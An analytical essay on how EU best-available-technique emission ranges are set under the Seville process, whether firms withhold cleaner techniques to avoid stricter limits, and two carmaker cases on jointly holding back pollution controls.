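The BAT-associated emission level is a range. For the lower, stricter end, the bureau and the working group start from the best performance that any plant achieves with BAT under normal operating conditions. They may exclude that result if they explain why in the BREF. For example, the plant with the lowest nitrogen oxide emissions might do badly on another pollutant. For the upper end, they consider how the whole set of plants using BAT performs. The guidance doesn't prescribe an average or a percentile for either end, so the group has to use its judgement.

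The Commission's BAT conclusions for cement, adopted in 2013, give a range of 200 to 450 milligrams per cubic metre, as a daily average, for nitrogen oxides from kilns that preheat their raw material. According to a note, the lower figure came from three plants, which used an easily burned raw mix and reported it as a monthly average. If those three had stayed out of the review, the lower end would have had to come from another, probably dirtier, plant.

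To see how much the choice of plants matters, suppose that ten kilns using BAT supply the data for such a range, and that the working group takes the lowest and highest figures as its ends. The kilns emit 200, 210, 220, 300, 330, 350, 380, 400, 430 and 450 milligrams.

| Plants and techniques included | Resulting range (mg per cubic metre) |
|---|---|
| All ten kilns | 200–450 |
| The three cleanest don't report | 300–450 |
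| The dirtiest doesn't report | 200–430 |
| An eleventh kiln using BAT reports 500 | 200–500 |
| Only the technique of the three cleanest counts as BAT | 200–220 |

Leaving out the three cleanest kilns moves the lower end by 100 but doesn't change the upper end. To loosen the upper end, an industry needs to add weak results, such as one from a kiln whose operator ran its cleaning equipment at half strength in the survey year. The bureau might reject such a result, but only if it can tell that the equipment was capable of more.

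Operators have most reason to fear the outcome in the last row of the table. In that row, the group has concluded from the three clean kilns that their technique should replace the others, and every kiln now has to get below 220. The group is unlikely to reach that conclusion from emission figures alone. It also has to know what the technique costs and whether it fits old kilns, and firms that would have to pay for the change hold much of this information. The most likely alternative source is a supplier with several customers.

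### Drafts, dissent and votes

After the data deadline, the bureau takes four to six months to write a first draft, and members then have two or three months to comment. New BREFs and complicated reviews usually need a second draft. At the final meeting the group looks for consensus, but a single member can't block a conclusion.

Members who disagree can have their "split view" recorded in the BREF under the name of their country or organisation. They need a technical, economic or environmental argument based on information that the bureau received before the draft or during the comment period. An association can't support a split view with cost data that it withheld until the final meeting, so firms that plan to argue that a limit is too expensive have to reveal some of their costs early.

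After a last round of comments, the stakeholder forum gives an opinion, which the Commission publishes. The 2024 revision requires this within six months of the final meeting. A committee of member state representatives then votes on the BAT conclusions, and the Commission adopts and publishes them in the EU's *Official Journal*. Industry sits in the forum but has no vote in the committee. Both bodies work from the finished draft, so a firm can do little to affect the result by withholding technical information at this stage.

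Under the guidance, a straightforward review should take 24 to 29 months from its launch to the final draft, or up to 39 months with a second draft. The ceramics review took about five years just to get from the kick-off meeting to the final meeting. For the review of metal and plastic surface treatment, the bureau's list dates the kick-off report to June 2022, and its *BREF News* (2026) lists the final meeting for 28 September to 2 October 2026. The revised directive limits each exchange of information to four years.

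Authorities normally have another four years after publication to update permits and make sure plants comply. If the ceramics conclusions appear at the end of 2026, a brickworks that reported a better technique at the kick-off meeting will face the resulting limit by the end of 2030, almost ten years after the meeting. In the earlier example of a firm that considers shelving a technique, the expected loss from revealing it would fall from about €23 million with a four-year wait to about €6 million with an eight-year wait, and almost to zero with a ten-year wait.

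### How permits use the range

Until the revision, a permit complied with the directive if it kept emissions anywhere within the range. In the preamble to the 2024 text, the European Parliament and Council complain that authorities had been setting limits at the laxest end without considering whether the plant could do better. They say this "discourages frontrunners from implementing more effective techniques". In the cement example, every kiln could have had a limit of 450, and whether the lower end was 200 or 300 did not directly affect any permit.

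Authorities must now set the strictest limit that each plant can achieve with BAT. The operator has to assess the whole range, analyse whether the plant could meet the strictest end, and show the best overall performance it can achieve. If the operator wants a looser limit, it has to show that BAT can't achieve a stricter one at that site. Member states that use general rules instead of individual limits have to do a similar analysis for each category of plant.

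This makes the cleanest plants' data much more important. If a kiln could reach 210 and the range is 200–450, its authority should set a limit at or near 210. But if the three cleanest kilns have stayed out of the review, so the range is 300–450, the authority has no basis in BAT for going below 300, and the kiln keeps a margin of 90. A firm that omits its best results now protects its own permit as well as other firms' permits.

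The revision also adds something close to an own-target ratchet. An operator that reports a cleaner way to run its kiln may get a stricter limit at the next permit review, even if no other plant does. The authority relies on the operator's own assessment to learn what the kiln can achieve, much as Soviet planners had to ask managers how much their factories could produce. It can compare the assessment with the BREF, since conclusions should now describe the circumstances in which plants reach the stricter part of the range, and it can ask a supplier, but it will still often know less than the operator.

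The new rule may still encourage leading firms, because competitors can no longer use a lax limit to avoid an expense the leader has already taken on. As in Puller's model, the leader benefits only if the rule costs its competitors sufficiently more than it costs the leader.

These effects will arrive slowly because existing plants follow the old rules until their sector gets new BAT conclusions or their permit changes. The preamble sets a deadline of 12 years for activities the directive already covered and 10 years for newly added ones, but the legislators expect most sectors to switch earlier.

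### Emerging techniques

An emerging technique is one that has not yet been developed commercially but could protect health and the environment better than existing BAT, or equally well at a greater saving. A BREF has a separate chapter for such techniques. Under the guidance, this chapter should include only techniques with a good chance of becoming BAT soon, and should give their likely performance, a preliminary estimate of costs and benefits, and a date when they might be available. Once a plant uses a technique on an industrial scale, it belongs in the chapter from which the working group selects BAT.

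While an innovator's burner is listed as an emerging technique, neither its competitors nor its own older plants have to match it. Building the first full-size version can change that, which gives the innovator a reason to stop at the pilot stage. A supplier, by contrast, benefits from being in either chapter, because the emerging chapter advertises its product and the BAT conclusions may oblige a whole industry to consider buying it.

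The 2024 revision gives firms several reasons to go further. An authority can exempt a plant from the usual limits for up to 30 months while the plant tests an emerging technique, up from nine months under the original directive. If the test fails, the operator can stop using the technique but must then comply with the plant's ordinary permit again. To keep using the technique, the plant must achieve at least the BAT-associated emission levels.

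BAT conclusions can now also contain emission levels for emerging techniques. An authority may give a plant that will meet those levels six years from publication to comply, instead of the four allowed for established techniques. The period can be up to eight years for a deep industrial transformation, meaning a major change of design or technology that cuts greenhouse gas emissions very substantially.

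An emerging technique now comes with a published number, which is a drawback for a firm that wants to keep its options open. The number doesn't bind other plants, but the next working group learns from it what to investigate.

The revision also creates a new source of information outside the BREF reviews. The innovation centre for industrial transformation and emissions, known as Incite, collects and analyses information on new techniques and publishes its findings, subject to the usual protection for confidential information. Industry, member states, research institutes, technology providers and environmental organisations assist it. The Commission must take its findings into account when it plans reviews and writes BREFs. The centre should concentrate on techniques that have reached at least level 6 or 7 on a common nine-level scale of technological readiness. At these levels, someone has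 demonstrated the technology in a realistic setting or a prototype in operation.

Incite makes it riskier for a firm to rely on its competitors' silence, because a university or supplier can report a similar technique without waiting for a review or joining the working group. It can do little about projects that firms cancel in the laboratory, and it may even give a firm that fears a stricter standard a reason to cancel sooner, before its prototype becomes visible.

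### Putting the revision into practice

Member states had until 1 July 2026 to write the revised directive into national law. The Commission missed the same deadline for amending its 2012 guidance on BREF reviews. The member state committee approved a draft on 13 July, according to the bureau's *BREF News* (2026), and Europalov's *Industriutslippsdirektivet (IED)* (2026) still listed the decision as a draft when the Norwegian government updated its note on 2 October.

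According to that note, the new guidance strengthens the rules on confidential information, gives emerging techniques a larger role in the BAT conclusions and brings Incite into the process. It also allows the Commission to revise only part of a BREF, so one important technique may not have to wait for a review of the entire sector. The Norwegian government expects the changes to lead to stricter and more extensive permits.

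Parts of the directive may change again. The European Commission has proposed what it calls "limited and targeted amendments" as part of a larger package to simplify environmental law. The member states agreed their position on 24 June 2026, as recorded in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU plans to cut red tape on batteries, emissions and data sharing* reports that the member states want to restore an inventory of hazardous chemicals that the Commission would have dropped, and to set a July 2030 deadline for plants' environmental management systems. The 2024 text set July 2027 for most plants. Neither change would affect how authorities choose a limit within the range or who may see confidential data.

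According to Eunews' *EU Council makes progress on the environmental omnibus packages* (2026), the European Parliament had not settled its position by the end of September, so negotiations on the final text could not begin. The EU institutions aim to finish this and their other simplification packages by the end of 2027.

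## Evidence on withholding and innovation under industrial-emission rules

The Seville process gives firms several opportunities to withhold a better technique, and the 2024 revision gives them more reason to do so. It is hard to find out whether they do, because a plant that stays out of a review does not appear in its data, and most participants who have described the working groups were there to argue for one side.

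### What participants reported

In April 2000, more than 450 officials, industry representatives and environmental campaigners met in Stuttgart to discuss the first BREFs. Germany's federal environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, published the conference papers as *The Sevilla process* (2000). Two of the speakers, Joachim Lohse and Knut Sander of a Hamburg research institute, had represented the European Environmental Bureau (EEB), a federation of environmental groups, in the working groups on cement, steel, refineries and other industries.

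Lohse and Sander said that the draft BREFs relied mostly on industry submissions, which left out the best-performing plants and those with abnormally high emissions. In other cases the drafts called an emission "insignificant" without giving a figure, although figures were easy to get. Lohse and Sander often had to find the facts themselves, and sometimes had to win a political dispute before the group would include what they found.

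Fear of a stricter limit would explain why the best plants were missing, but not why the dirtiest were. In the example of the ten kilns, leaving out the dirtiest lowers the upper end of the range from 450 to 430, so an industry that cared only about lax limits would have reported that kiln. Perhaps the worst plants weren't using BAT and would not have counted anyway. But associations that simply picked plants they considered typical or respectable would also have produced both gaps.

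The two men also reported that some members dismissed good results that did reach the groups. These members found the evidence for an emission level insufficient even when ten plants achieved it and at least one country required it by law. They treated the best plants as local exceptions, but took a single old plant's inability to adopt a technique as enough to show that the technique wasn't BAT. If this was common, a firm had little need to conceal a good result, because its association could openly persuade the group to disregard it.

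Industry speakers at the same conference gave a different picture. Javier Targhetta, the president of the copper producer Atlantic Copper, told industries still awaiting review, "Do not hold back data." He thought the Seville office could handle confidential information well. He said the industry's greatest fear was that local inspectors would copy the lowest figure in a BAT range into permits without considering anything else. That fear is close to the ratchet, but he still recommended openness. A speech to regulators is weak evidence of what companies do in private, and in 2000 BREFs were still only guidance.

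Eddy van Bouwel of ExxonMobil Chemical was more reserved. He said competitors are not free to share every detail of their operations, particularly where a technique that prevents pollution at its source is part of confidential know-how. This is ordinary trade secrecy, but it affects the techniques that outsiders are least likely to know about, because a chemical company's own way of running its reactor has no manufacturer trying to sell it, as a filter does.

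Suppliers were a weaker check on the industry than their interests would suggest. According to Christian Hey, who spoke for the EEB, companies that build industrial plants had no formal place in the working groups, though the organisers consulted them informally. The justification was that pressure from customers left these companies hardly able to discuss technical options and costs. In Heyes and Kapur's model, a supplier gains from a stricter standard and has no reason to keep quiet. But a real supplier that depends on repeat orders from the same ten cement companies may decide that the gain from one stricter limit doesn't justify offending them.

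### Who took part, and where the levels ended up

Koutalakis (2005), in *Regulatory Effects of Participatory Environmental Networks*, built a database of 2,027 participants in the working groups on 33 BREFs from contact lists published by the Seville office. National governments supplied 44.4% of the participants, individual firms 19.7%, industry associations 18.4%, research institutes 8.7% and environmental groups 2.5%. Participants from firms and industry associations outnumbered those from environmental groups by about fifteen to one. Only 0.8% of the plants covered by the directive took part directly, so nearly all plants relied on others to represent them.

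Cost may account for much of this. Atlantic Copper's president put the industry's effort on the non-ferrous metals BREF at about 3,000 working days and more than €1 million, and an industry association cited by Koutalakis estimated that taking part effectively in a working group costs a similar sum. A small company with a cleaner process might not take part because it can't afford to.

Koutalakis then examined how the groups had settled their disagreements in the first six completed BREFs. The groups had either adopted ranges wide enough to include the great majority of plants or moved towards the average of the reported emissions. Koutalakis presents this trend as tentative because it rests on only six documents. Among the participants, environmental experts thought it slowed the spread of new techniques, while others thought it set a realistic target for the dirtiest plants.

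When a standard is set near the average, a leading firm's own result moves it very little, since an improvement at one of ten equal plants shifts their average by only a tenth as much. But the firm also can't expect to raise its rivals' costs, because most of them already comply. If the first BREFs did settle near the average, revealing a good technique would have neither hurt nor helped a firm much.

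Other academic work on the directive addresses different questions. Schoenberger (2009), who had worked in the Seville office, describes the process and its participants in *Integrated Pollution Prevention and Control in Large Industrial Installations* and calls the resulting levels "very ambitious". This verdict is hard to reconcile with the complaint that industry kept the best plants out. Bettina Lange's *Implementing EU Pollution Control* (2008) examines how the duty to use BAT works in practice at EU level, in the United Kingdom and in Germany.

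Koutalakis, Buzogany and Börzel (2010), in *When soft regulation is not enough*, studied how four countries applied the directive while BREFs were still non-binding. Flexible rules worked only where both regulators and firms had the knowledge, money and political capacity to use them. Elsewhere, firms could fail to comply and permits could stop imposing real requirements. Poor data from a country without these resources may therefore mean that nobody there was able to collect better data.

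None of these studies was designed to separate fear of a stricter limit from a firm's other reasons for withholding an innovation. To do that, a researcher would need to know what plants could achieve as well as what they reported, and compare firms that stood to lose from a stricter limit with similar firms that didn't.

### Whether firms shared less once the levels became binding

The 2010 directive turned BAT-associated emission levels from guidance into limits that permits normally have to respect. If firms had been withholding techniques to avoid stricter limits, this change should have made them more cautious about disclosing them, especially the firms with the lowest emissions. There is some sign that the change affected how industry argued, but much less that it reduced what firms disclosed.

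The Industrial Emissions Alliance's *Industry proposals for improvement of BAT information exchange* (2014) contains the clearest sign that industry treated emission figures differently once they could become binding. The alliance, which represented 17 industrial sectors, wanted working groups to start from the understanding that BAT conclusions in the older BREFs were "not fit for purpose" under the new directive, because some existing plants might be technically or economically unable to meet them. A plant that honestly reported a good monthly average could fairly object if the same figure became a daily limit, so the alliance's position doesn't necessarily show that the older figures had revealed too much.

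There is also evidence against withholding. In 2011, as the first binding conclusions were being prepared, 13 industry associations signed a joint position asking for "full transparency" for everyone who contributed to a review or used its results. Orgalim, which represents Europe's technology industries, reported that the associations were worried about losing technical content the working groups had agreed. An industry that wanted to hide information from regulators would probably not have asked for this, although an association can favour an open procedure while one of its members keeps a particular burner secret.

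Chemical companies sent the Seville office almost 800 non-confidential questionnaires and more than 200 containing confidential business information for a later review of waste gases, according to Petrochemicals Europe's *Waste Gas Chemicals BREF*. The firms kept the confidential figures from competitors but gave them to the officials who would draft the limits, as one would expect if they were protecting trade secrets rather than trying to avoid a tighter standard. This doesn't rule out concealment, since a questionnaire can contain accurate figures but omit a successful pilot. The working group also decided that it needed more time to complete the data and correct some of them.

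The most specific accusation comes from EEB (2021), which said the steel lobby had used business confidentiality to hide how much energy and water its plants used to process ferrous metals. It also alleged that people working for an operator had taken the place of government delegates at technical meetings. Data on energy and water would have helped the working group set binding consumption standards, so companies that feared such standards had a reason to withhold the figures. But competitors can also infer a good deal about a plant's costs from its energy use per tonne of steel. To distinguish the two motives, one would have to know whether the companies refused the figures to everyone or only to other members of the group.

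The issue is still open. EEB (2026) responded to a survey of working group members' views for the current review of the iron and steel BREF. The survey covers 18 topics, including confidential business information and how to select the sites that will provide data.

Even a full count of questionnaires before and after 2010 wouldn't show whether firms were withholding information. Binding limits gave firms more reason to be careful about what they disclosed, but also led reviewers to ask for much more evidence on what existing plants achieve, so the total could rise while the best plants dropped out. A useful comparison would follow the same plants through two reviews and check whether those with the lowest emissions in the first were less likely to take part in the second.

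### What each side wants from the data

Industry bodies and environmental groups both want to collect less data, but from different plants. *Improvement proposals of the BAT process*, from BDI, the main federation of German industry, asks for "Reducing data collection to the essential". The Industrial Emissions Alliance wants reviewers to request only data relevant to the emission ranges, explain why they need the data and respect claims of confidentiality. EEB's *Proposals for an EU BREF Process fit for the 2050 goals* (2024) proposes collecting data only from plants that use the most effective techniques.

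The industry's position fits the ratchet account, since less data gives officials fewer chances to discover what a plant could achieve, but it also fits a wish to save work. The alliance pointed out that the chemical industry alone had to deal with eight sector and seven cross-sector BREFs with a limited number of experts. Some of its other proposals would make concealment harder. It supported more site visits, and it wanted working groups to reject any information that the other members and the Seville office couldn't verify.

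Industry has gone further in proposing how to turn emissions data into a range. Eurometaux (2020), which represents Europe's non-ferrous metals producers, attached to its comments on the revision of the directive a paper that several industrial sectors had signed in 2017. The paper proposed setting the upper end of a range at the highest emission from plants using generally applicable BAT. The lower end would be the highest emission from plants using the best-performing technique, excluding results that occur only under "specific circumstances", such as a strict local air or water standard, unusual raw materials or techniques that few EU plants use.

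In the ten-kiln example, the three cleanest kilns emit 200, 210 and 220 milligrams per cubic metre. If they share the best technique, the lower end under the proposal would be 220 instead of the working group's 200. If the group decided that the kilns' raw materials were unusual, it would exclude all three, and the lower end would be at least 300.

Firms that fear the ratchet would want this result. There is also a respectable technical case for it, since the actual cement range did depend on three plants with an easily burned raw mix. If officials promise to ignore exceptional results, an exceptional plant can report its emissions without worrying that they will lead to a tighter standard. The proposal would therefore give the public more information about what plants can achieve, but it would also weaken the legal requirement to achieve it.

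The EEB's complaints are nearly the opposite. It objects to ranges whose upper end is at least three times the lower end, and to established associations that speak for the whole industry and sideline its frontrunners. It considers the process vulnerable to the "good will of operators", who decide how fully to answer the questionnaires. It wants no information about environmental performance to be kept confidential. It also says that some governments still include plant operators in their delegations, and names six countries that did so in the ceramics review.

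We would expect results much like these if leading firms kept quiet and lagging firms spoke up, but also if nobody hid anything and a large group negotiated until most members could accept the outcome. The EEB wants stricter limits, so it has reason to describe the process as captured. Its specific claims about ranges and delegations are easy to check against public documents, but its explanation of firms' behavior is an inference.

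The EEB calculates that an average of 12.2 years passes between the date of the plant data and the date when plants apply the resulting conclusions. It presents this delay as proof that BAT is backward-looking. The delay also weakens a firm's incentive to conceal a technique, as in the earlier example of the firm considering whether to shelve one. Faster reviews, which the EEB wants for good environmental reasons, would strengthen that incentive.

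Some gaps in the data arise because authorities do not share what firms have already reported. The EU identifies the most efficient 10% of plants to set benchmarks for its carbon market. The EEB has had to ask for that list to be shared with the Seville office. In a separate complaint to the European Ombudsman, it contested the European Commission's refusal to give it data on the 10% most efficient performers.

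*Strengthening chemicals management in Best Available Techniques Reference Documents* (Suhr, Forsius and colleagues, 2021) reports that most BAT conclusions don't cover hazardous substances systematically. Operators can't be blamed for leaving out substances that reviewers never asked about. Suhr, Forsius and colleagues, who work for the Finnish, German and Swedish environmental authorities, recommend that reviewers use data companies already submit under EU chemicals law and bring more chemists into the working groups.

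### Whether technology-based rules slow innovation

When a firm chooses not to develop a technique, there is no unanswered questionnaire to show it, so the evidence has to come from the pace of invention. *Reforming Environmental Law* (1985), by the American law professors Bruce Ackerman and Richard Stewart, is the best-known case against technology-based rules. They argued that uniform BAT requirements waste money because the same reduction costs some plants far more than others. They also argued that the rules fall hardest on new plants, which have no workers to lay off and few political defenders, so companies keep old, dirty plants running longer. In their view, BAT can get established equipment installed but gives firms little reason to look for something better, and may even discourage them from looking. They preferred tradable pollution permits, because a firm that found a cheaper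 way to cut emissions could profit from every extra tonne it cut.

Howard Latin replied in the same year, in *Ideal versus Real Regulatory Efficiency*, that such critics compared BAT in practice with a theoretical alternative. A regulator who tailors limits to each plant or locality needs information that is mostly held by the firms, and they can dispute every additional judgement. Uniform standards may be crude, but a short-staffed agency can issue and enforce them. Wagner's later defence adds that a technology-based rule can reward the firm whose invention becomes the standard.

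The two sides of the innovation debate are partly discussing different firms. Ackerman and Stewart describe a polluter that gains nothing from cleaning up beyond the limit, while Wagner describes a pioneer that gains because other firms have to follow. Neither argument can establish how much invention the rules produce, but the history of sulphur dioxide control gives some idea.

Margaret Taylor, Edward Rubin and David Hounshell (2005), in *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation*, studied technologies that control sulphur dioxide emissions from American coal-fired power plants. The most important is the scrubber, which washes the gas out of the exhaust. They combined more than a century of patent records with interviews, conference papers and data on equipment cost and performance. Inventors filed few relevant patents before the federal government began to regulate the gas seriously around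 1970, and many more afterwards. Regulation, and the expectation of it, appeared to stimulate invention more than public research spending did. The capital cost of a scrubber for a standard plant fell by roughly half over about two decades, as suppliers and operators learned from the units that power companies had installed to comply with the rules.

This is good evidence against the broad claim that technology-based rules stop innovation, but much weaker evidence about withholding. Power companies mostly bought their scrubbers, and the suppliers who developed them gained customers from each stricter rule. Patents are also public, so patent counts exclude anything a polluter invented and kept secret.

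In *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990*, David Popp (2003) found that before 1990, when new plants had to install scrubbers that met a fixed removal rate, inventors mostly made scrubbers cheaper to run and made little progress on how much sulphur dioxide they removed. After Congress introduced tradable permits in 1990, which made each extra tonne removed worth money, new patents did improve removal. This supports Ackerman and Stewart on the direction of research, though the fall in costs under the older rules supports their opponents.

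A fixed limit can explain Popp's result without a ratchet, because it gives firms no reward for doing better than the limit, even if they are certain that it will never change. A ratchet also makes doing better costly. To detect that effect, a researcher would have to compare two groups of firms under equally strict limits, only one of which expected its own results to tighten the next limit.

European evidence consists largely of case studies. White and Parashar (2007), in *Phase 2*, a report for the British environment ministry, examined six sets of environmental rules, including the directive's predecessor as it applied to food and drink companies. They distinguished between diffusion, in which firms adopt techniques already in use, and innovation, which improves on the best existing techniques. They concluded that the traditional combination of prescriptive rules and pollution-treatment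 equipment had brought major environmental benefits but was less likely to make firms more competitive, and could lock in inefficient technology. They also concluded that innovation needed long time horizons, clear goals and freedom to choose how to reach them.

Such case studies can show how firms and officials understood a rule, but they can't separate its effect from other changes in the industry. German officials at the Stuttgart conference, for instance, said that Germany's clear emission limits had triggered research and development. They had presumably seen companies respond, but they were also defending their country's approach to regulation.

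White and Parashar suggested regulating in two phases, first encouraging some firms to go beyond the minimum and then making successful innovations mandatory for the rest. They expected firms to compete to be first and to avoid being left behind. As in Puller's model, whether firms would do so depends on how much more the second phase costs rivals than the innovator, and how easily rivals can copy the innovation.

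### Grading the evidence

None of these accounts contains direct evidence of a ratchet, which would be a record of a firm deciding to conceal, delay, under-use or abandon a technique because it expected a tighter limit. Indirect evidence comes from behaviour that the ratchet predicts and at least some rival explanations do not.

| Finding | What it supports | Grade | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
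| Best plants missing from early industry submissions | Concealment | Indirect, from interested witnesses | Associations chose typical plants; small firms couldn't afford to take part |
| Steel companies' alleged refusal to share energy and water data | Concealment | Indirect, from one side | Protecting costs from competitors |
| Industry requests for less data and fewer exceptional results | Concealment | Compatible with other causes | Workload; plants that really are unusual |
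| Early BREF levels near the average | Lenient limits | Compatible with other causes | Negotiation among many members |
| More scrubber patents and lower costs under US rules | Innovation by suppliers | Direct on invention, silent on withholding | Other changes in energy markets and technology |
| Little progress in removal rates before 1990 | Weak incentive to exceed a fixed limit | Indirect | No reward for extra reductions, with or without a ratchet |

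A proposal by the EEB may produce better evidence. The EEB wants operators of the best plants to volunteer, at the start of a review, an assessment of whether they can meet the strictest end of the current range. If firms with patents or a large cost advantage volunteered, but firms with equally clean plants and no such advantage did not, the difference would be hard to attribute to workload or the cost of attending meetings.

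## Carmakers accused or convicted of jointly holding back cleaner technology

Competition authorities can demand companies' internal documents and question their employees, so a cartel investigation is more likely than a BREF review to uncover a record of firms deciding to hold back a cleaner technique. In two such investigations, the US government accused American carmakers in 1969 of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and the EU fined German carmakers in 2021 for colluding on the cleaning of diesel exhaust. Neither case arose under the Seville process. Both concern agreements between competitors, so they can't show how often a firm acting alone withholds a cleaner technique.

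### The alleged American agreements

In the early 1950s it became clear that cars were a main cause of smog. On 1 July 1955 the American carmakers signed an agreement to share patents and technical data on pollution-control devices, under the direction of their trade association, the Automobile Manufacturers Association. According to Judge Real (1973), in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, an opinion in later lawsuits, the companies also agreed not to publish their development data or offer a finished device to the public unless all of them consented.

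The Justice Department sued the association, General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors on 10 January 1969, accusing them of conspiring to eliminate competition in developing and installing pollution controls and in buying patents from outsiders. The State of Washington's *Motion for Leave to File Complaint and Complaint* (1970), which 14 other states joined, made similar charges and gave more detail about the alleged agreements.

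According to the states, the carmakers jointly appraised any patent that an outside inventor offered to one of them. If one company took a licence, the inventor had to offer the others terms at least as good. A carmaker therefore couldn't get ahead of the rest by licensing a better device, so it had little reason to bid for one. The companies also allegedly agreed to restrict publicity about their research.

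They also allegedly fixed a common date for installing each device and agreed at least three times to try to delay installation. The best-known example involves a device that feeds unburned fuel vapour from the crankcase back into the engine. In 1961, the states alleged, the carmakers agreed to keep it off cars sold outside California until the 1963 models, although they could have installed it nationwide a year earlier and some were willing to. In late 1962 and 1963 they allegedly agreed to delay an improved version, which California's pollution board had indicated it would make mandatory.

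Time's *Autos*, a report on the federal suit, says the Justice Department also accused executives of lying when they claimed it would be "technologically impossible" to fit new exhaust controls to all 1966 models. According to the department, the companies eventually fitted the devices only because firms outside the industry had developed similar ones.

### A settlement without a trial

Before it sued, the government presented its evidence to a grand jury, which sat for 18 months and returned no indictment. Care for Crash Victims' *1970 Pollution Control Efforts*, a list of documents from the period, includes a congressman's 1971 release of a secret Justice Department memo that had recommended criminal prosecution. Some officials evidently thought the case was strong, but no court tested that view.

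The two sides negotiated for eight months and settled. According to the court's opinion in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (C.D. Cal. 1970), states and cities that hoped to sue for damages wanted the carmakers to admit liability. The carmakers refused to settle on those terms. The judge approved the decree in October 1969 without an admission, and the Supreme Court affirmed his decision the following March. Under US law, private plaintiffs can't use a consent decree of this kind as evidence that the defendants broke the law.

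The decree barred the companies from sharing confidential information on emission-control technology and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982). A looser version, the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982), allowed joint research but still prohibited agreements to limit the development of pollution controls or delay their installation. Carmakers had to license the devices they had pooled before the 1969 decree, royalty-free, to anyone who asked. They also had to send the Justice Department a copy of any agreement with another manufacturer to restrict publicity about their research. These terms expired after five years.

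Later lawsuits didn't establish the facts either. States and cities asked Judge Real to make the carmakers pay to fit pollution controls to cars already on the road. For the hearing, the plaintiffs conceded that they did not need to prove any specific delay, and Real assumed that the companies had made some agreement to delay installation. He ruled that competition law couldn't provide the remedy, because smog came from the lawful sale of millions of cars and was at most a public nuisance. An appeals court dismissed the suits in 1976, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1976).

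The carmakers argued that each would have met more frustration and failure working alone. Real called the results of their cooperation "less than spectacular" and thought individual companies had often used the agreement for selfish ends. But he also pointed out that sharing patents was not in itself illegal.

### What the American carmakers may have feared

Even if every allegation is true, the carmakers could have had several motives. In 1955 they faced public pressure over smog, but there was not yet a standard that regulators could tighten in response to good performance. The carmakers therefore had reason to fear a first requirement rather than a ratchet. Their incentive to hold back technology would be much the same, however, if officials were likely to require whatever device the industry showed to work.

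Cost is a simpler explanation for the alleged delay of the crankcase device than fear of regulation. Fear of regulation is a weak explanation because cars sold in California had the device from the 1961 models, so officials already knew that it worked. The device added $5 to $10 to the price of a car, or $43 million to $86 million a year at the industry's 1966 output of 8.6 million passenger cars. A buyer who paid for it got almost none of the benefit, because everyone breathes the same air. If some companies were willing to install it anyway, an agreement would have kept the others from looking worse by comparison.

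The improved version is a better candidate, because California's board was waiting to require it. If no manufacturer fitted the improvement, the board might have doubted that it was ready. But even a company that expected the requirement regardless would have saved money by delaying the improvement for a year.

The claim about the 1966 models is the closest example of the ratchet effect. A company that finds a device too expensive only needs to call it impossible if it might be forced to install it. If the executives knew the claim was false, they were concealing their capabilities to avoid a legal requirement. But the government never had to prove that they knew, and engineers can honestly doubt that a new device will work on every model by a fixed date.

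*Strategic responses to automobile emissions control* (Yao, 1988) presents the model mentioned earlier, in which firms jointly spend too little on research. The assumption that competitors decide jointly would be odd in most industries, but it suits the American carmakers if, as the states alleged, they had agreed to do all their pollution-control research "on a non-competitive basis".

Joint delay also makes a deadline harder to enforce. *Enforcing Time Inconsistent Government Regulations* (Kleit 1988) considers rules that require firms to invest before the rules take effect. If a firm hasn't invested enough by then, enforcing the rule can be very costly to society. A regulator could perhaps stop one unprepared carmaker from selling cars while its competitors met the demand, but it could hardly stop all of them. Carmakers can therefore expect a postponement if none of them is ready, but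 one that falls behind alone takes a serious risk.

### What the German carmakers agreed

The European case concerns selective catalytic reduction, which removes nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust. The car injects a urea solution, sold as AdBlue, into the hot exhaust gas. The urea breaks down into ammonia, which reacts with the nitrogen oxides on a catalyst to form nitrogen and water. Within limits, injecting more solution reduces nitrogen oxide emissions but empties the AdBlue tank sooner.

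A car with a 16-litre tank of exhaust-cleaning fluid that must last 16,000 kilometres, until the next service, can use an average of one litre per 1,000 kilometres. If its engineers want to inject 1.5 litres per 1,000 kilometres to clean the exhaust better, they have to fit a 24-litre tank or ask the driver to refill about every 10,700 kilometres. Carmakers that agree on tank size and the distance between refills have therefore largely agreed on how thoroughly their cars will clean the exhaust.

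According to the European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021), a letter from its competition department, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, coordinated tank sizes and refill ranges between June 2009 and October 2014. They also shared their assumptions about how much solution an average car would use. IAAF's *European Commission fines car manufacturers €875 million for restricting competition*, which reproduces the official announcement, describes regular technical meetings at which the companies avoided competing to clean better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so.

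EU competition law prohibits agreements that limit technical development, as carsales notes in its report on the case. Emission law sets a minimum standard for every car, and each manufacturer can decide how far to go beyond it to win customers. The Commission objected because the companies had removed the uncertainty about what their rivals would do. Ashurst, a law firm, describes the infringement as an agreement not to exploit the technology's full potential above the legal standard. Because such an agreement can by its nature restrict competition, the Commission did not need to measure how much cleaner the cars would otherwise have been. The decision does not depend on any car having exceeded its legal emission limit, and it is separate from the scandal that broke in 2015 over Volkswagen's manipulation of emission tests.

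It was the first EU cartel decision based only on a restriction of technical development, without price fixing or market division, according to DieselNet. The Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875,189,000. Daimler paid nothing because it had told the Commission about the cartel, according to Slaughter and May's *Competition & Regulatory Newsletter* (2021). All three eventually admitted taking part, according to Bristows' *European Commission requires diesel car makers to clean up their act* (2021), so the evidence of joint withholding is much better than in the American case. The Commission had also accused the companies of restricting competition on particle filters for petrol cars, but it dropped that charge for insufficient evidence.

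### Whether the German carmakers feared stricter limits

The carmakers under-used a technique that everyone in the industry knew about. If one company had sold diesel cars far cleaner than the law required, EU legislators could have cited them as proof that a stricter limit was practicable. The carmakers had reason to think about this, because they also discussed a common position on future emission laws.

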